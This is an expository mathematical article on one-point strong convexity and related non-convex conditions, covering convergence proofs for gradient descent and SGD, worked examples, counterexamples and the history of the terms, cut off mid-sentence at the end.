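# One-point strong convexity and the convergence of gradient descent in over-parameterised neural networks

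## The condition and why it makes gradient descent converge

A function satisfies one-point strong convexity in a region if, at every point there, the negative gradient has a component towards one chosen point that is at least a fixed positive multiple of the distance to it. Machine learning theorists use this condition to prove that gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, reaches a minimum of a non-convex function.

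### Loss, gradient descent and convexity

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, here one long vector x, until a loss f(x) is small. The loss measures the network's error, usually as an average over the training examples. Its gradient ∇f(x), the vector of partial derivatives, points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent (GD) steps the other way:

x ← x − η∇f(x),

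where η > 0 is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes the same update with an estimate of the gradient from a random batch of training examples. Each estimate is noisy but cheap, and right on average.

The classical theory of GD concerns convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the chord between two of their points. A function is strongly convex, with constant μ > 0, if for all x and y

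f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (μ/2)‖y − x‖²,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product and ‖·‖ the length of a vector. For a twice continuously differentiable function this amounts to saying that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has no eigenvalue below μ at any point. Such a function has exactly one minimum. If its gradient also changes at a bounded rate, GD with a suitable step size approaches the minimum at a linear rate, meaning that every step cuts the distance by at least a fixed factor. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as "the clean convex world", and adds that neural networks are not generally in it.

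One reason a neural network's loss can fail to be strongly convex is that its neurons are interchangeable. A common kind of neuron, the ReLU, takes an input z and outputs max(0, ⟨w, z⟩), where w is the neuron's weight vector. If a network adds up the outputs of several such neurons, swapping the weights of two of them doesn't change the total. So if two neurons have different weights at a minimum, swapping those weights gives a second minimum elsewhere in parameter space, which a strongly convex function can't have.

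Much of the theory on such networks uses the teacher-student setting, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed teacher network of the same form. A student with as many neurons as its teacher is exactly parameterised. "Over-parameterised" can mean either that the student has more neurons than the teacher, perhaps only one more (the mild sense), or that the network has more parameters than there are training examples, often far more (the wide sense). Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, point out that the best-known arguments about very wide networks cannot explain why one or two extra neurons already make training easier, so it matters which sense a theorem uses.

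### The definition

Choose a reference point x*, usually a minimum, and a region around it. The function f is one-point strongly convex in the region, with respect to x*, if there is a μ > 0 such that

⟨∇f(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ μ‖x − x*‖² for every x in the region.

The inner product measures how closely the GD direction, −∇f(x), agrees with x* − x, the vector from x to x*. Dividing both sides by ‖x − x*‖ shows that the component of −∇f(x) towards x* must be at least μ times the distance to x*. The inequality does not limit the component perpendicular to x* − x, so the path to x* may wind.

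Strong convexity implies the condition. If we write the strong convexity inequality once from x to the minimum x* and once from x* to x, and add the two, the function values cancel. The gradient at x* is zero, so the definition above remains. The converse is false, because the one-point condition constrains only pairs of points that include x*, while strong convexity constrains every pair. Li and Yuan (2017) illustrate this in *Convergence Analysis of Two-layer Neural Networks with ReLU Activation* with a surface whose negative gradient points inwards everywhere, although some chords from the centre run below the surface.

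A convergence proof also needs a limit on the gradient's size, since a step in a good direction can still overshoot. The usual limit is the upper error bound,

‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x − x*‖,

which holds whenever the gradient vanishes at x* and changes no faster than L per unit of distance. The two inequalities together force μ ≤ L, because an inner product never exceeds the product of the lengths.

### The proof of convergence

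Let x⁺ = x − η∇f(x) be the point after one step. Expanding the square gives an exact identity:

‖x⁺ − x*‖² = ‖x − x*‖² − 2η⟨∇f(x), x − x*⟩ + η²‖∇f(x)‖².

One-point strong convexity bounds the middle term and the upper error bound takes care of the last:

‖x⁺ − x*‖² ≤ ‖x − x*‖² − 2ημ‖x − x*‖² + η²L²‖x − x*‖²

= (1 − 2ημ + η²L²)‖x − x*‖².

The factor in brackets is a parabola in η. It lies below 1 for every η between 0 and 2μ/L², and it is smallest at η = μ/L², where it equals 1 − μ²/L². After T steps of that size,

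‖x_T − x*‖² ≤ (1 − μ²/L²)^T ‖x_0 − x*‖².

For smaller steps, η ≤ μ/L², the last term is at most ημ, so the factor is at most 1 − ημ, which is how many papers state the rate. Guille-Escuret, Goujaud and colleagues (2022) give essentially this proof in *Gradient Descent Is Optimal Under Lower Restricted Secant Inequality*, and remark that it is short because the two assumptions directly bound the two terms that the expansion produces.

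The distance to x* shrinks at every step, but the calculation doesn't involve the value of the loss, so it doesn't rule out the loss sometimes increasing.

The alignment cosine is the cosine of the angle between ∇f(x) and x − x*. The two assumptions together keep it at or above μ/L. *No Wrong Turns* (Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best possible gradient step from a given point multiplies the squared distance to x* by exactly 1 minus the square of this cosine. This follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because the best step along the gradient direction ends at the foot of the perpendicular from x*. Setting the cosine to its smallest allowed value, μ/L, gives the worst-case factor 1 − μ²/L².

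The proof uses the two inequalities at each iterate, so every iterate must lie in the region where they hold. This is guaranteed if the region contains the ball of radius r around x* and GD starts inside that ball. Each step then brings the iterate closer to x*, so it stays in the ball and the inequalities hold at the next step. In a region of another shape, an iterate can move closer to x* and still cross the boundary.

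Proofs about networks therefore often first show by some other argument that the iterate reaches the right region, then apply the contraction. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example. The model has to recover a single hidden direction in d dimensions from a number of random examples proportional to d, where each label is the square of the input's component along that direction, capped at a constant. Starting from a very small random vector, GD first takes on the order of (log d)/η steps in a search phase, while the iterate turns towards the hidden direction and grows. After that, one-point strong convexity holds with a constant that depends on neither d nor the number of examples, and the error falls geometrically.

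### Why the constant must be positive

Suppose f satisfies only ⟨∇f(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0, the case μ = 0. The factor becomes 1 + η²L², which exceeds 1 for every step size, and GD can in fact fail to converge to x*. For example, take f(u, v) = v²/2 with the origin as reference point. The inner product is v², so the condition holds, but GD from (1, 1) converges to (1, 0), at distance 1 from the origin. Even a strictly positive inner product away from x* does not guarantee a linear rate. For f(x) = x⁴ the inner product is 4x⁴, which is positive everywhere except at 0, but after t steps GD is still at a distance of roughly 1/√(8ηt), so each further decimal digit takes a hundred times as many steps.

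Safran and colleagues require μ > 0 because with μ = 0 the gradient can be arbitrarily close to perpendicular to the direction of the minimum. They cite *Optimizing Star-Convex Functions* (Lee and Valiant, 2015), which gives the example (√|u| + √|v|)², whose only minimum is the origin. At the point (1, 0.0001) the gradient is about (1.01, 101), which is about 89.4 degrees from the line through the origin. Gradient descent jumps to one of the axes and then oscillates across it, making hardly any progress along it.

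This function does not quite match the case it is supposed to illustrate, because it satisfies the one-point inequality with μ = 1 inside the unit disc, away from the axes. It violates the upper error bound instead, since its gradient grows without limit near the axes. Near-orthogonal gradients can come from a vanishing μ or an unbounded L, and a convergence proof has to exclude both.

### Noisy gradients

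With SGD the update is x_{t+1} = x_t − ηg_t, where the random vector g_t equals ∇f(x_t) on average and has mean squared length at most G². Expanding the square as before and taking expectations gives

E‖x_{t+1} − x*‖² ≤ (1 − 2ημ) E‖x_t − x*‖² + η²G².

The last term no longer shrinks with the distance, because the noise remains when the iterate is close to x*. The squared error therefore falls geometrically only until it reaches a floor of order ηG²/μ. A smaller step size lowers the floor but slows the descent towards it.

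Li and Yuan's lemma balances the two. For a run of T steps it fixes the step size at η = (1 + α) log T/(μT), for any chosen α > 0. The contribution of the starting error is then at most D²/T^(1+α), where D bounds the distance between the iterates and x*, and the floor is what remains. Once T is large enough for the floor to dominate,

E‖x_T − x*‖² ≤ (1 + α) G² log T/(μ²T).

So the squared error is of order log T/T. Li and Yuan stress that this shows only that SGD with a fixed step size ends up close to x* if the step is small, not that it converges to x*.

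For strongly convex functions, SGD achieves order 1/T without the logarithm, a standard result that *A General Framework for Analyzing Stochastic Dynamics in Learning Algorithms* (2020) restates. The logarithm comes from the fixed step size, not from the weaker curvature. If the t-th step has size 1/(μt) instead, the recursion above yields at most G²/(μ²T) by induction, with no further use of convexity. The lemma also assumes that all iterates stay in the region, which is a more serious limitation. The ball argument proves this for exact gradients, but noise can move an iterate out of the ball, and anyone who applies the lemma must rule that out separately.

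### A worked example

Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, used the function

f(x) = x² + 3 sin²x

to show that GD can converge linearly without convexity. It is a parabola with ripples. The slope is f′(x) = 2x + 3 sin 2x and the second derivative is f″(x) = 2 + 6 cos 2x, which ranges from 8 at the origin down to −4 at x = π/2. The function is plainly not convex.

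With x* = 0 the one-point condition reads x f′(x) ≥ μx², so μ is the smallest value of

f′(x)/x = 2 + 3 sin(2x)/x.

That minimum is about 0.70, near x = ±2.25. The ratio is largest near the origin, where it approaches 8. The condition therefore holds on the whole real line with μ ≈ 0.70 and L = 8. This agrees with *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2026), which remarks that the function satisfies the restricted secant inequality. That inequality is the same as one-point strong convexity when there is only one minimiser.

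With the theorem's step size of μ/L² ≈ 0.011, each step multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − μ²/L² ≈ 0.9924. At that rate, halving the distance takes about 180 steps, because its square must fall to a quarter.

Now take a step size of 0.1, about nine times larger, and start at x = 3:

| Step | x | f′(x) | Next distance ÷ current distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 5.162 | 0.828 |
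| 1 | 2.484 | 2.065 | 0.917 |
| 2 | 2.277 | 1.592 | 0.930 |
| 3 | 2.118 | 1.570 | 0.926 |
| 4 | 1.961 | 1.811 | 0.908 |
| 5 | 1.780 | 2.341 | 0.868 |
| 6 | 1.546 | 3.241 | 0.790 |
| 7 | 1.222 | 4.371 | 0.642 |
| 8 | 0.785 | 4.570 | 0.418 |
| 9 | 0.328 | 2.485 | 0.242 |
| 10 | 0.079 | 0.633 | 0.203 |
| 11 | 0.016 | | |

The distance halves within seven steps, and after eleven it is 0.016. The guarantee would allow about 1,370 steps to reach that distance. At η = 0.1 the general bound does not guarantee convergence, because 1 − 2ημ + η²L² is about 1.5, which would allow the squared distance to grow by half at every step.

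The bound is loose because the proof treats the weakest pull towards x* and the largest gradient as occurring at the same point. This cannot happen in one dimension, where the gradient has no component perpendicular to the direction of x*. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηf′(x)/x, and at η = 0.1 this factor always lies between 0.2 and about 0.93.

In many dimensions both can occur at once, and then the bound is exact. Guille-Escuret, Goujaud and colleagues prove that for any first-order method, meaning one that picks its next point from the points, loss values and gradients seen so far, there is a function with these constants on which the squared distance to the minimum falls no faster than by the factor 1 − μ²/L² per step. In their construction, each gradient gives the method as little information as possible about where the minimum is. After each query, the minimum could still be any point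 on a sphere, whose radius shrinks only by the factor √(1 − μ²/L²) per step. Wherever the method goes next, some point on the sphere is at least one radius away. The sphere also loses one dimension per query, so the argument covers fewer steps than there are dimensions, but this is a mild restriction for a network with millions of parameters. Momentum and similar accelerations therefore do not improve the worst case.

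The one-point condition is weaker than strong convexity, and its bound can require many more steps. When L/μ = 100, it needs about 13,900 steps to halve the distance, compared with about 35 under the classical bound for a strongly convex function whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L. Guille-Escuret, Goujaud and colleagues warn against overinterpreting such comparisons, because the same function can have a larger μ and a smaller L under the one-point definitions than under the classical ones. Still, the number of steps grows with the square of L/μ under the one-point bound, but only in proportion to L/μ under the classical bound.

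### The Hessian form

Safran and colleagues state the definition in two forms. The first is the gradient form above. The second, for twice differentiable functions, asks for a λ > 0 such that

(x − x*)ᵀ ∇²f(x) (x − x*) ≥ λ‖x − x*‖² for every x in the region,

where ∇²f(x) is the Hessian. In words, the function must curve upwards at x along the line to x*. They remark that the Hessian form follows easily from the gradient form. In general it does not, and the rippled parabola is a counterexample. In one dimension the Hessian form says f″(x) ≥ λ, and f″ is negative between about 0.96 and 2.19. In the table, the iterates from 2.118 down to 1.222 cross this stretch and get closer to 0 at every step, although the Hessian form fails at each of them.

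The implication runs the other way. If ∇f(x*) = 0 and the region contains the segment from x* to x, then

⟨∇f(x), x − x*⟩ = ∫₀¹ (x − x*)ᵀ ∇²f(x* + t(x − x*)) (x − x*) dt,

and under the Hessian form the integrand is at least λ‖x − x*‖² at every t. The gradient form follows with μ = λ. It needs only the average curvature along the segment to be positive, where the Hessian form needs positive curvature at every point of it. Only the gradient form enters the convergence proof.

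If the Hessian is continuous, a loss is one-point strongly convex near x* exactly when it is strongly convex near x*. Applying the gradient form at points x* + tv and letting t go to 0 gives vᵀ∇²f(x*)v ≥ μ‖v‖² for every direction v. All eigenvalues of the Hessian at x* are then at least μ, and by continuity they remain positive in some small ball around x*. Farther from x*, the one-point condition can hold where strong convexity fails. For x² + 3 sin²x, strong convexity fails before |x| = 1, whereas the gradient form holds on the whole line.

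### No second stationary point

If GD reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, it stays there. A region where the one-point condition holds has no stationary point other than x*. If ∇f(x) = 0 at some x in the region, then the left side of the definition is 0, so 0 ≥ μ‖x − x*‖². Since μ is positive, x = x*.

For a network, this means that the region cannot be the whole parameter space if swapping two neurons turns one minimum into another. This restriction is mild when the minima are isolated points, because a small enough ball around any one of them excludes the rest, and the condition may well hold there. But when the minima form a continuous curve or surface, the condition fails on every ball around x*, however small, because each ball contains other minima.

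## Stronger and weaker conditions, and what each guarantees

One-point strong convexity belongs to a family of about a dozen conditions, most of which make gradient descent converge to a minimum of a non-convex function. Some hold even when the minima form a continuous curve or surface, and some permit faster methods than gradient descent.

In the table, g is the gradient ∇f(x), f* is the minimum value, p is the reference point and d = ‖x − p‖. "Gap" means f(x) − f*, and V means d² + (2/L)(f(x) − f*). The last column assumes an L-Lipschitz gradient, that is, ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. This is stronger than the upper error bound, which only compares x with x*. The step size is 1/L unless the table gives another.

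| Condition | Inequality | Reference point p | Many minimisers? | Guarantee for GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | ⟨g, x − y⟩ ≥ f(x) − f(y) + (μ/2)‖x − y‖² for all y | every point y | no | d² to the minimum shrinks by 1 − μ/L per step |
| Quasi-strong convexity | ⟨g, x − p⟩ ≥ f(x) − f* + (μ/2)d² | nearest minimiser | yes | d² shrinks by 1 − μ/L |
| Star-convexity | ⟨g, x − p⟩ ≥ f(x) − f* | fixed minimiser | yes, in a star shape | gap ≤ Ld₀²/t after t steps |
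| Quasar-convexity | ⟨g, x − p⟩ ≥ θ(f(x) − f*) | fixed minimiser | yes, in a star shape | gap ≤ Ld₀²/(θt) |
| Strong quasar-convexity | ⟨g, x − p⟩ ≥ θ(f(x) − f*) + (θμ/2)d² | fixed minimiser | no | V shrinks by 1 − θμ/L, if μ ≤ L |
| One-point strong convexity | ⟨g, x − p⟩ ≥ μd² | fixed point | no | V shrinks by 1 − μ/L |
| Restricted secant inequality | ⟨g, x − p⟩ ≥ μd² | nearest minimiser | yes | V shrinks by 1 − μ/L |
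| Regularity condition | ⟨g, x − p⟩ ≥ ad² + b‖g‖² | nearest equivalent solution | yes | d² shrinks by 1 − 4ab, with step 2b |
| PL | ½‖g‖² ≥ λ(f(x) − f*) | none | yes | gap shrinks by 1 − λ/L |
| Quadratic growth | f(x) − f* ≥ (μ/2)d² | nearest minimiser | yes | none |

Every row except PL and quadratic growth gives a lower bound on the same inner product. These rows differ in the bound and in the choice of p.

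### Fixed and nearest reference points

The choice of reference point p matters for the function f(u, v) = v²/2. The function isn't one-point strongly convex around the origin, because every point on the line v = 0 is a minimiser. If p is instead the nearest minimiser, (u, 0), the inner product and the squared distance both equal v², so the restricted secant inequality holds with μ = 1.

The convergence proof still works with this change. After a step, a different minimiser may be nearest, but it can't be farther away than the old one. The distance to the set of minimisers therefore shrinks at least as fast as the distance to the old minimiser. *Exponential Convergence for Distributed Smooth Optimization Under the Restricted Secant Inequality Condition* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses the nearest minimiser in this way to prove linear convergence for a network of cooperating agents whose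 joint loss is neither convex nor uniquely minimised.

When the set of minimisers is curved, the restricted secant inequality can fail at some points. For example, the minimisers of f(x) = (‖x‖² − 1)² in the plane form the unit circle. At radius r, the inner product of the gradient with the displacement from the nearest minimiser is 4r(r + 1)(r − 1)², so the inequality holds with constant 3 wherever r ≥ ½. It fails at the centre, where the gradient is zero but every minimiser is at distance 1.

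Quasar-convexity excludes the circle. It makes the loss non-decreasing along every ray from p. If y is another minimiser, no point between p and y can have a higher loss than y, so the whole segment consists of minimisers. The set of minimisers must therefore be star-shaped around p. *Quasar-Convex Optimization* (Ahookhosh, de Brito and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the minimisers fill a thick cross. The function is quasar-convex with respect to every point in the cross's central square, but not with respect to any point in the arms outside it.

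A fixed reference point can still work for a flat set of minimisers if the proof is restricted to the directions in which GD moves. Suppose f(x) = h(Ax), where h is strongly quasar-convex and A is a matrix with more columns than rows, as in linear regression with more parameters than examples. Then f is constant along every direction that A maps to zero, so it can't be strongly quasar-convex on the whole space. But its gradient is Aᵀ∇h(Ax), so GD never moves in those directions. Ahookhosh and colleagues prove that the strong inequality still holds on the slice x̄ + range(Aᵀ) through a minimiser x̄, with μ multiplied by the square of A's smallest nonzero singular value. The minimiser in the same slice as the starting point can therefore serve as the reference point. For v²/2 with GD started at (1, 1), this minimiser is (1, 0), which is the point GD converges to.

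### What one-point strong convexity implies

Suppose f is one-point strongly convex with constant μ around its minimiser x*, and has an L-Lipschitz gradient. The Lipschitz assumption gives two standard facts:

- The gap is at most (L/2)d².
- A gradient step of size 1/L lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2L).

PL follows from the first fact. The one-point inequality gives μd² ≤ ‖g‖d, and hence ‖g‖ ≥ μd. Therefore

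½‖g‖² ≥ ½μ²d² ≥ (μ²/L)(f(x) − f*),

which is PL with λ = μ²/L.

For strong quasar-convexity, divide the one-point inequality by some θ > 0 and add f* ≥ f(x) − (L/2)d². The result is

f* + (1/θ)⟨g, x − x*⟩ ≥ f(x) + (μ/θ − L/2)d².

This is strong quasar-convexity with parameter θ and curvature 2μ/θ − L, which is positive for every θ below 2μ/L. Karimi and colleagues choose θ = μ/L, which makes the curvature L. Conversely, dropping the non-negative term θ(f(x) − f*) from strong quasar-convexity leaves one-point strong convexity with constant θμ/2. So for functions with a Lipschitz gradient, the two conditions describe the same class, though converting between them can make the constants much worse.

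Going through PL gives GD a factor of 1 − μ²/L² on the loss, the same factor that the upper error bound gives for the squared distance. A direct argument does better. With a step of 1/L, the usual expansion of the squared distance, combined with the second fact, gives

‖x⁺ − x*‖² ≤ (1 − 2μ/L)d² + (2/L)(f(x) − f(x⁺)).

Moving f(x⁺) to the left produces V on that side:

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − 2μ/L)d² + (2/L)(f(x) − f*).

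By the first fact (2/L)(f(x) − f*) ≤ d², so we can spend μ/L of the distance term on shrinking the loss term, which leaves V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − μ/L)V(x). Since V is at most 2d² at the start,

‖x_T − x*‖² ≤ 2(1 − μ/L)^T ‖x₀ − x*‖².

The number of steps now grows with L/μ rather than its square. For L/μ = 100, about 207 steps are guaranteed to halve the distance to x*, compared with 13,900 under the upper error bound alone. For the rippled parabola x² + 3 sin²x, the number falls from about 180 to 23. However, the distance may rise at first by up to a factor of √2, so if the condition holds only on a ball of radius r, GD has to start within r/√2 of x*.

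The same calculation gives the two quasar rates in the table. For strong quasar-convexity, it gives V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − θμ/L)d² + (1 − θ)(2/L)(f(x) − f*). When μ = 0, the distance term does not contract, but summing the inequalities over t steps shows that the gap f(x) − f* is then at most Ld₀²/(θt).

Strong convexity reaches PL with no loss in the constant. As *Lectures on optimization* (2026) shows, setting y = x* in the definition gives

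f(x) − f* ≤ ‖g‖d − (μ/2)d² ≤ ‖g‖²/(2μ),

since the middle expression is largest at d = ‖g‖/μ. The proof uses only the pair x, x*, so it works for quasi-strong convexity too.

PL in turn implies quadratic growth. Along the curve of steepest descent from x, the loss falls by ‖g‖ds over a short length ds, so √(f − f*) falls by ‖g‖ds/(2√(f − f*)), which PL makes at least √(λ/2)ds. The curve's total length is therefore at most √(2(f(x) − f*)/λ). Since the curve ends at a minimiser, the distance d from x to the nearest minimiser has the same bound. Squaring gives f(x) − f* ≥ (λ/2)d².

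### Counterexamples to the converses

None of these implications holds in reverse in general. Three of the functions below come from a set of separating examples that Karimi and colleagues worked out with the help of the AI model Gemini.

| Condition that holds | Condition that fails | Function | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-strong convexity | convexity | x⁴ + x³ + 0.35x² | second derivative is −0.05 at x = −¼ |
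| One-point strong convexity | star-convexity | x² + 3 sin²x | at x = 2.25, xf′(x) ≈ 3.5 but f(x) ≈ 6.9 |
| Restricted secant inequality | one-point strong convexity | v²/2 on the plane | a whole line of minimisers |
| Quasar-convexity | PL and quadratic growth | x⁴ | too flat at 0 |
| PL | restricted secant inequality | r²(1 + ½ sin(φ − 10 log r)) | the gradient can point the wrong way |
| Quadratic growth | PL | ½x² − 4x + (3/2)log(x² + 1) + 4 arctan x | slope is 0 at x = 2, where the loss is 0.84 |

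The PL example, written in polar coordinates r and φ, is a bowl with spiral grooves and a single minimum at the origin. Karimi and colleagues call it the "toilet flush". At the point (0.98, −0.20) the inner product ⟨g, x⟩ is about −3.1 and the alignment cosine is −0.99, so a small gradient step moves almost directly away from the minimum. PL allows this because it controls how fast the loss falls but doesn't constrain the direction of the step. GD still converges linearly, because it follows the groove round and down.

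Quadratic growth alone does not guarantee that GD reaches a minimiser. For example, a function with derivative x(x − 2)²/(x² + 1) satisfies quadratic growth and has its minimum at 0, but GD with small steps from any point to the right of 2 converges to 2.

In one dimension, PL implies the restricted secant inequality because a path cannot spiral. In higher dimensions, PL alone does not keep the alignment cosine away from zero. If PL holds and the cosine is at least some a > 0 everywhere, then PL and quadratic growth together give ‖g‖ ≥ λd, so the inner product is at least aλd². Ahookhosh and colleagues state that a function with a Lipschitz gradient, a unique minimiser and the PL property is strongly quasar-convex exactly when its alignment cosine has a positive lower bound.

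These distinctions disappear close to an isolated minimum x* of a twice continuously differentiable loss f. Quadratic growth there makes every eigenvalue of the Hessian at x* positive, so f is strongly convex on a small ball around x* and every condition in the table holds. The spiral is an exception because it has no second derivative at the origin. The choice of condition therefore matters far from the minimum, at kinks like those a ReLU network's training loss can have, and where minima are not isolated. For non-isolated minima, Karimi and colleagues cite Rebjock and Boumal's result that PL and quadratic growth remain equivalent near the minima of a twice continuously differentiable function, even when those minima form a continuum.

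### Sums of losses

A training loss is an average over examples, and these conditions carry over to a sum when all its terms share a reference point. When one-point inequalities around the same x* are added, their constants add too. A single example's loss is usually flat in many directions, so its constant is zero, but the average can still have a positive constant if the examples together cover every direction.

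One-point conditions can fail for a sum of functions that don't share a reference point. Martínez-Rubio (2025) gives an example in *Smooth Quasar-Convex Optimization with Constraints*. The function (x² + 1/8)^(1/6) is quasar-convex with θ = ½ on [−5, 5], but adding the small quadratic (x + 12.23)²/100 creates a local maximum at x = −2, so the sum isn't quasar-convex for any θ. Weight decay, a common penalty on the size of a network's parameters, adds a similar quadratic, centred at the origin rather than at the minimum of the loss.

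Martínez-Rubio cites a theorem of Nesterov about classes of functions that contain all linear functions and are closed under addition and positive scaling. If every stationary point of every function in such a class is a global minimum, then every function in the class is convex. So if a condition weaker than convexity holds for all linear functions, is preserved under positive scaling and guarantees that stationary points are global minima, it cannot also be preserved under addition. Proving that each example's loss satisfies such a condition therefore does not by itself prove that the average loss does.

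### The regularity condition of phase retrieval

Phase retrieval means recovering a vector x* from the squared magnitudes of its inner products with known vectors, as in imaging when a detector records only intensity. With real numbers, x* and −x* produce the same data. In low-rank matrix recovery, the unknown is a matrix M = UUᵀ. Replacing U with UR, where R is any rotation matrix, leaves M unchanged, so the solutions for U form a continuous set. In both problems, the natural reference point is the equivalent solution nearest to the current iterate x.

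Candès, Li and Soltanolkotabi proved linear convergence for phase retrieval with what they called a regularity condition:

⟨g, x − p⟩ ≥ ad² + b‖g‖², with a, b > 0.

The extra term pays for the squared gradient in the expansion of the distance. After one step,

‖x⁺ − p‖² ≤ (1 − 2ηa)d² − η(2b − η)‖g‖²,

and for any η ≤ 2b we can drop the last term. The choice η = 2b gives the factor 1 − 4ab.

The regularity condition combines the two assumptions of the basic convergence proof into one inequality. Dropping b‖g‖² leaves the one-point inequality with μ = a. Dropping ad² leaves b‖g‖² ≤ ‖g‖d, an upper error bound with L = 1/b. Conversely, if the one-point inequality and the upper error bound hold with constants μ and L, half of μd² is at least (μ/(2L²))‖g‖², so the regularity condition holds with a = μ/2 and b = μ/(2L²). Then 4ab = μ²/L² and the step size 2b is μ/L², the same rate and step size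 as in the original theorem. Bounds on a and b obtained directly from the problem may be better.

### When momentum helps

Momentum methods add a multiple of the previous step to each gradient step. For strongly convex functions with a Lipschitz gradient, Nesterov's version improves the convergence factor from 1 − μ/L to about 1 − √(μ/L). For L/μ = 10,000, this means roughly a hundred times fewer steps.

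The lower bound described above rules out any such gain under the restricted secant inequality and the upper error bound alone. Guille-Escuret and colleagues also checked this numerically for the heavy-ball method, a simple form of momentum, with μ = 0.1 and L = 1. They ran a computer-assisted worst-case analysis over a grid of settings and found the best rate at zero momentum and a step size of μ/L² = 0.1. Step sizes between 0.05 and 0.15 did about equally well.

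The reason is that the gradient at one point constrains the gradients at other points very little. Guille-Escuret and colleagues prove that a list of points and gradients is compatible with some function in the class whenever each point separately satisfies the two inequalities for the same set of minimisers. A gradient g at x places x* inside the ball that has the segment from x to x − g/μ as a diameter, and outside the ball of radius ‖g‖/L around x. It gives no information about the gradient at a neighbouring point. Momentum combines successive gradients, but in this class an adversary can choose each one separately.

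Hinder, Sidford and Sohoni nevertheless obtained acceleration under strong quasar-convexity, using a method that runs a line search at each iteration to decide how to combine its past points. In *Study of the behaviour of Nesterov Accelerated Gradient*, Hermant, Aujol and colleagues (2024) report that this method matches the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor, and that a later randomised method by Wang and Wibisono reaches a rate of 1 − θ√(μ/L) on average. They also show that Nesterov's method needs no line search if the function also satisfies a bound on how sharply it curves downwards.

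The two results are consistent because acceleration also assumes a Lipschitz gradient. The hard functions of Guille-Escuret and colleagues equal a plain quadratic everywhere except in tiny balls around the points that the method queries. Inside each ball, the gradient changes from the quadratic's value to the adversary's, and it changes faster when the ball is smaller. This satisfies the upper error bound, which compares the gradient only with the distance to x*, but not a Lipschitz bound with the same L. When the gradient is L-Lipschitz, the rate proved above bounds the squared distance for GD with step 1/L by 2(1 − μ/L)^T times its initial value. After about 0.7L/μ steps, this factor falls below (1 − μ²/L²)^T, the optimal factor without the Lipschitz assumption. So if the space has enough dimensions for the lower bound to cover that many steps, the hard function for this version of GD can't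 have an L-Lipschitz gradient.

How much a one-point strongly convex loss gains from acceleration depends on its quasar constants. If all we know is μ and L, the translation gives parameter θ and curvature 2μ/θ − L, and the accelerated factor becomes

1 − √(θ(2μ/L − θ)).

The best choice is θ = μ/L, which gives 1 − μ/L. Plain GD with step 1/L already has this factor, so the accelerated theorem improves on it only if a separate argument shows that θ is much larger than μ/L. For example, with θ = ½ and L/μ = 10,000, the bound per step is 1 − 0.00005 for GD and 1 − 0.005 for the accelerated method.

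PL alone gives no acceleration either. Yue, Fang and Lin, whose result Hermant and colleagues describe, proved that every first-order method needs on the order of (L/λ) log(1/ε) gradients on some PL function to reduce the gap by a factor ε, and GD achieves this up to a constant. A bound on the angle changes the picture again. Hermant (2026), in *Acceleration for Polyak-Łojasiewicz Functions with a Gradient Aiming Condition*, adds a lower bound a on the alignment cosine and derives strong quasar-convexity with θ = a√(λ/L). (Work on very wide networks uses the name "aiming condition" for a different inequality, which compares the inner product with the loss.)

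### Names

The vocabulary is a mess, and a reader who moves between papers should check the formula and the reference point every time.

- **Quasi-strong convexity** also goes by "strong star-convexity" and "weak strong convexity". One paper uses "weak strong convexity" for quadratic growth plus convexity.
- **The restricted secant inequality** has the alias "correlated-point error bound", and with convexity added it becomes "restricted strong convexity". Karimi and colleagues use the nearest minimiser, as here. Ahookhosh and colleagues write the same name over the version with a fixed minimiser, which is one-point strong convexity.
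- **Strong quasar-convexity** has a fixed minimiser in most papers, which forces that minimiser to be unique. Karimi and colleagues use the nearest one. Their statement that it is equivalent to the restricted secant inequality is about that version.
- **Quasar-convexity** began as "weak quasi-convexity". It has little to do with ordinary quasi-convexity, which requires the points below any given loss to form a convex set.

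### Origins and recent extensions

PL is the oldest of the non-convex conditions. In 1963, Polyak published it in Russian as an assumption under which GD converges linearly, and Łojasiewicz published a local version in French. According to Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, a German paper by Leżański from the same year also discusses such a condition. The three later arrived at the same inequality while looking for the assumption that gives the shortest proof of linear convergence for least squares. They first called it "strong invexity", but that name was already in use, so they chose the present one in 2016. Their paper also ordered the competing conditions by strength.

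Researchers defined the one-point conditions while working on different problems. Nesterov and Polyak defined star-convexity in 2006. Zhang and Yin introduced the restricted secant inequality in 2013, while studying convex problems with multiple minimisers. In 2015 Lee and Valiant gave a polynomial-time algorithm for star-convex functions, including ones on which GD stalls. Hardt, Ma and Recht then defined weak quasi-convexity to show that GD can learn linear dynamical systems, in which a hidden state evolves according to a fixed matrix. Hinder, Sidford and Sohoni renamed weak quasi-convexity "quasar-convexity" and studied its strong form.

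Recent work extends these results to constraints, non-smooth functions and weaker conditions. Martínez-Rubio studies the minimisation of quasar-convex functions over a convex set of diameter D. Projected GD reaches a gap of ε in O(LD²/(θ²ε)) steps, one factor of 1/θ more than the unconstrained bound in the table. A new accelerated method needs about √(LD²/ε)/θ gradients up to logarithmic factors, the same order as without constraints.

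Ahookhosh and colleagues replace gradient steps with proximal steps, each of which minimises the function plus a penalty proportional to the p-th power of the distance moved. The method needs no gradient, so it also covers functions with kinks. Under strong quasar-convexity it converges linearly from any start for p = 2 and faster than linearly for p > 2. Comparing these rates with those of GD makes the method look better than it is, because each proximal step requires solving a non-convex minimisation problem.

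Khademi and Lara (2026), in *Weakly Quasar-Convex Optimization*, weaken the inequality itself, to

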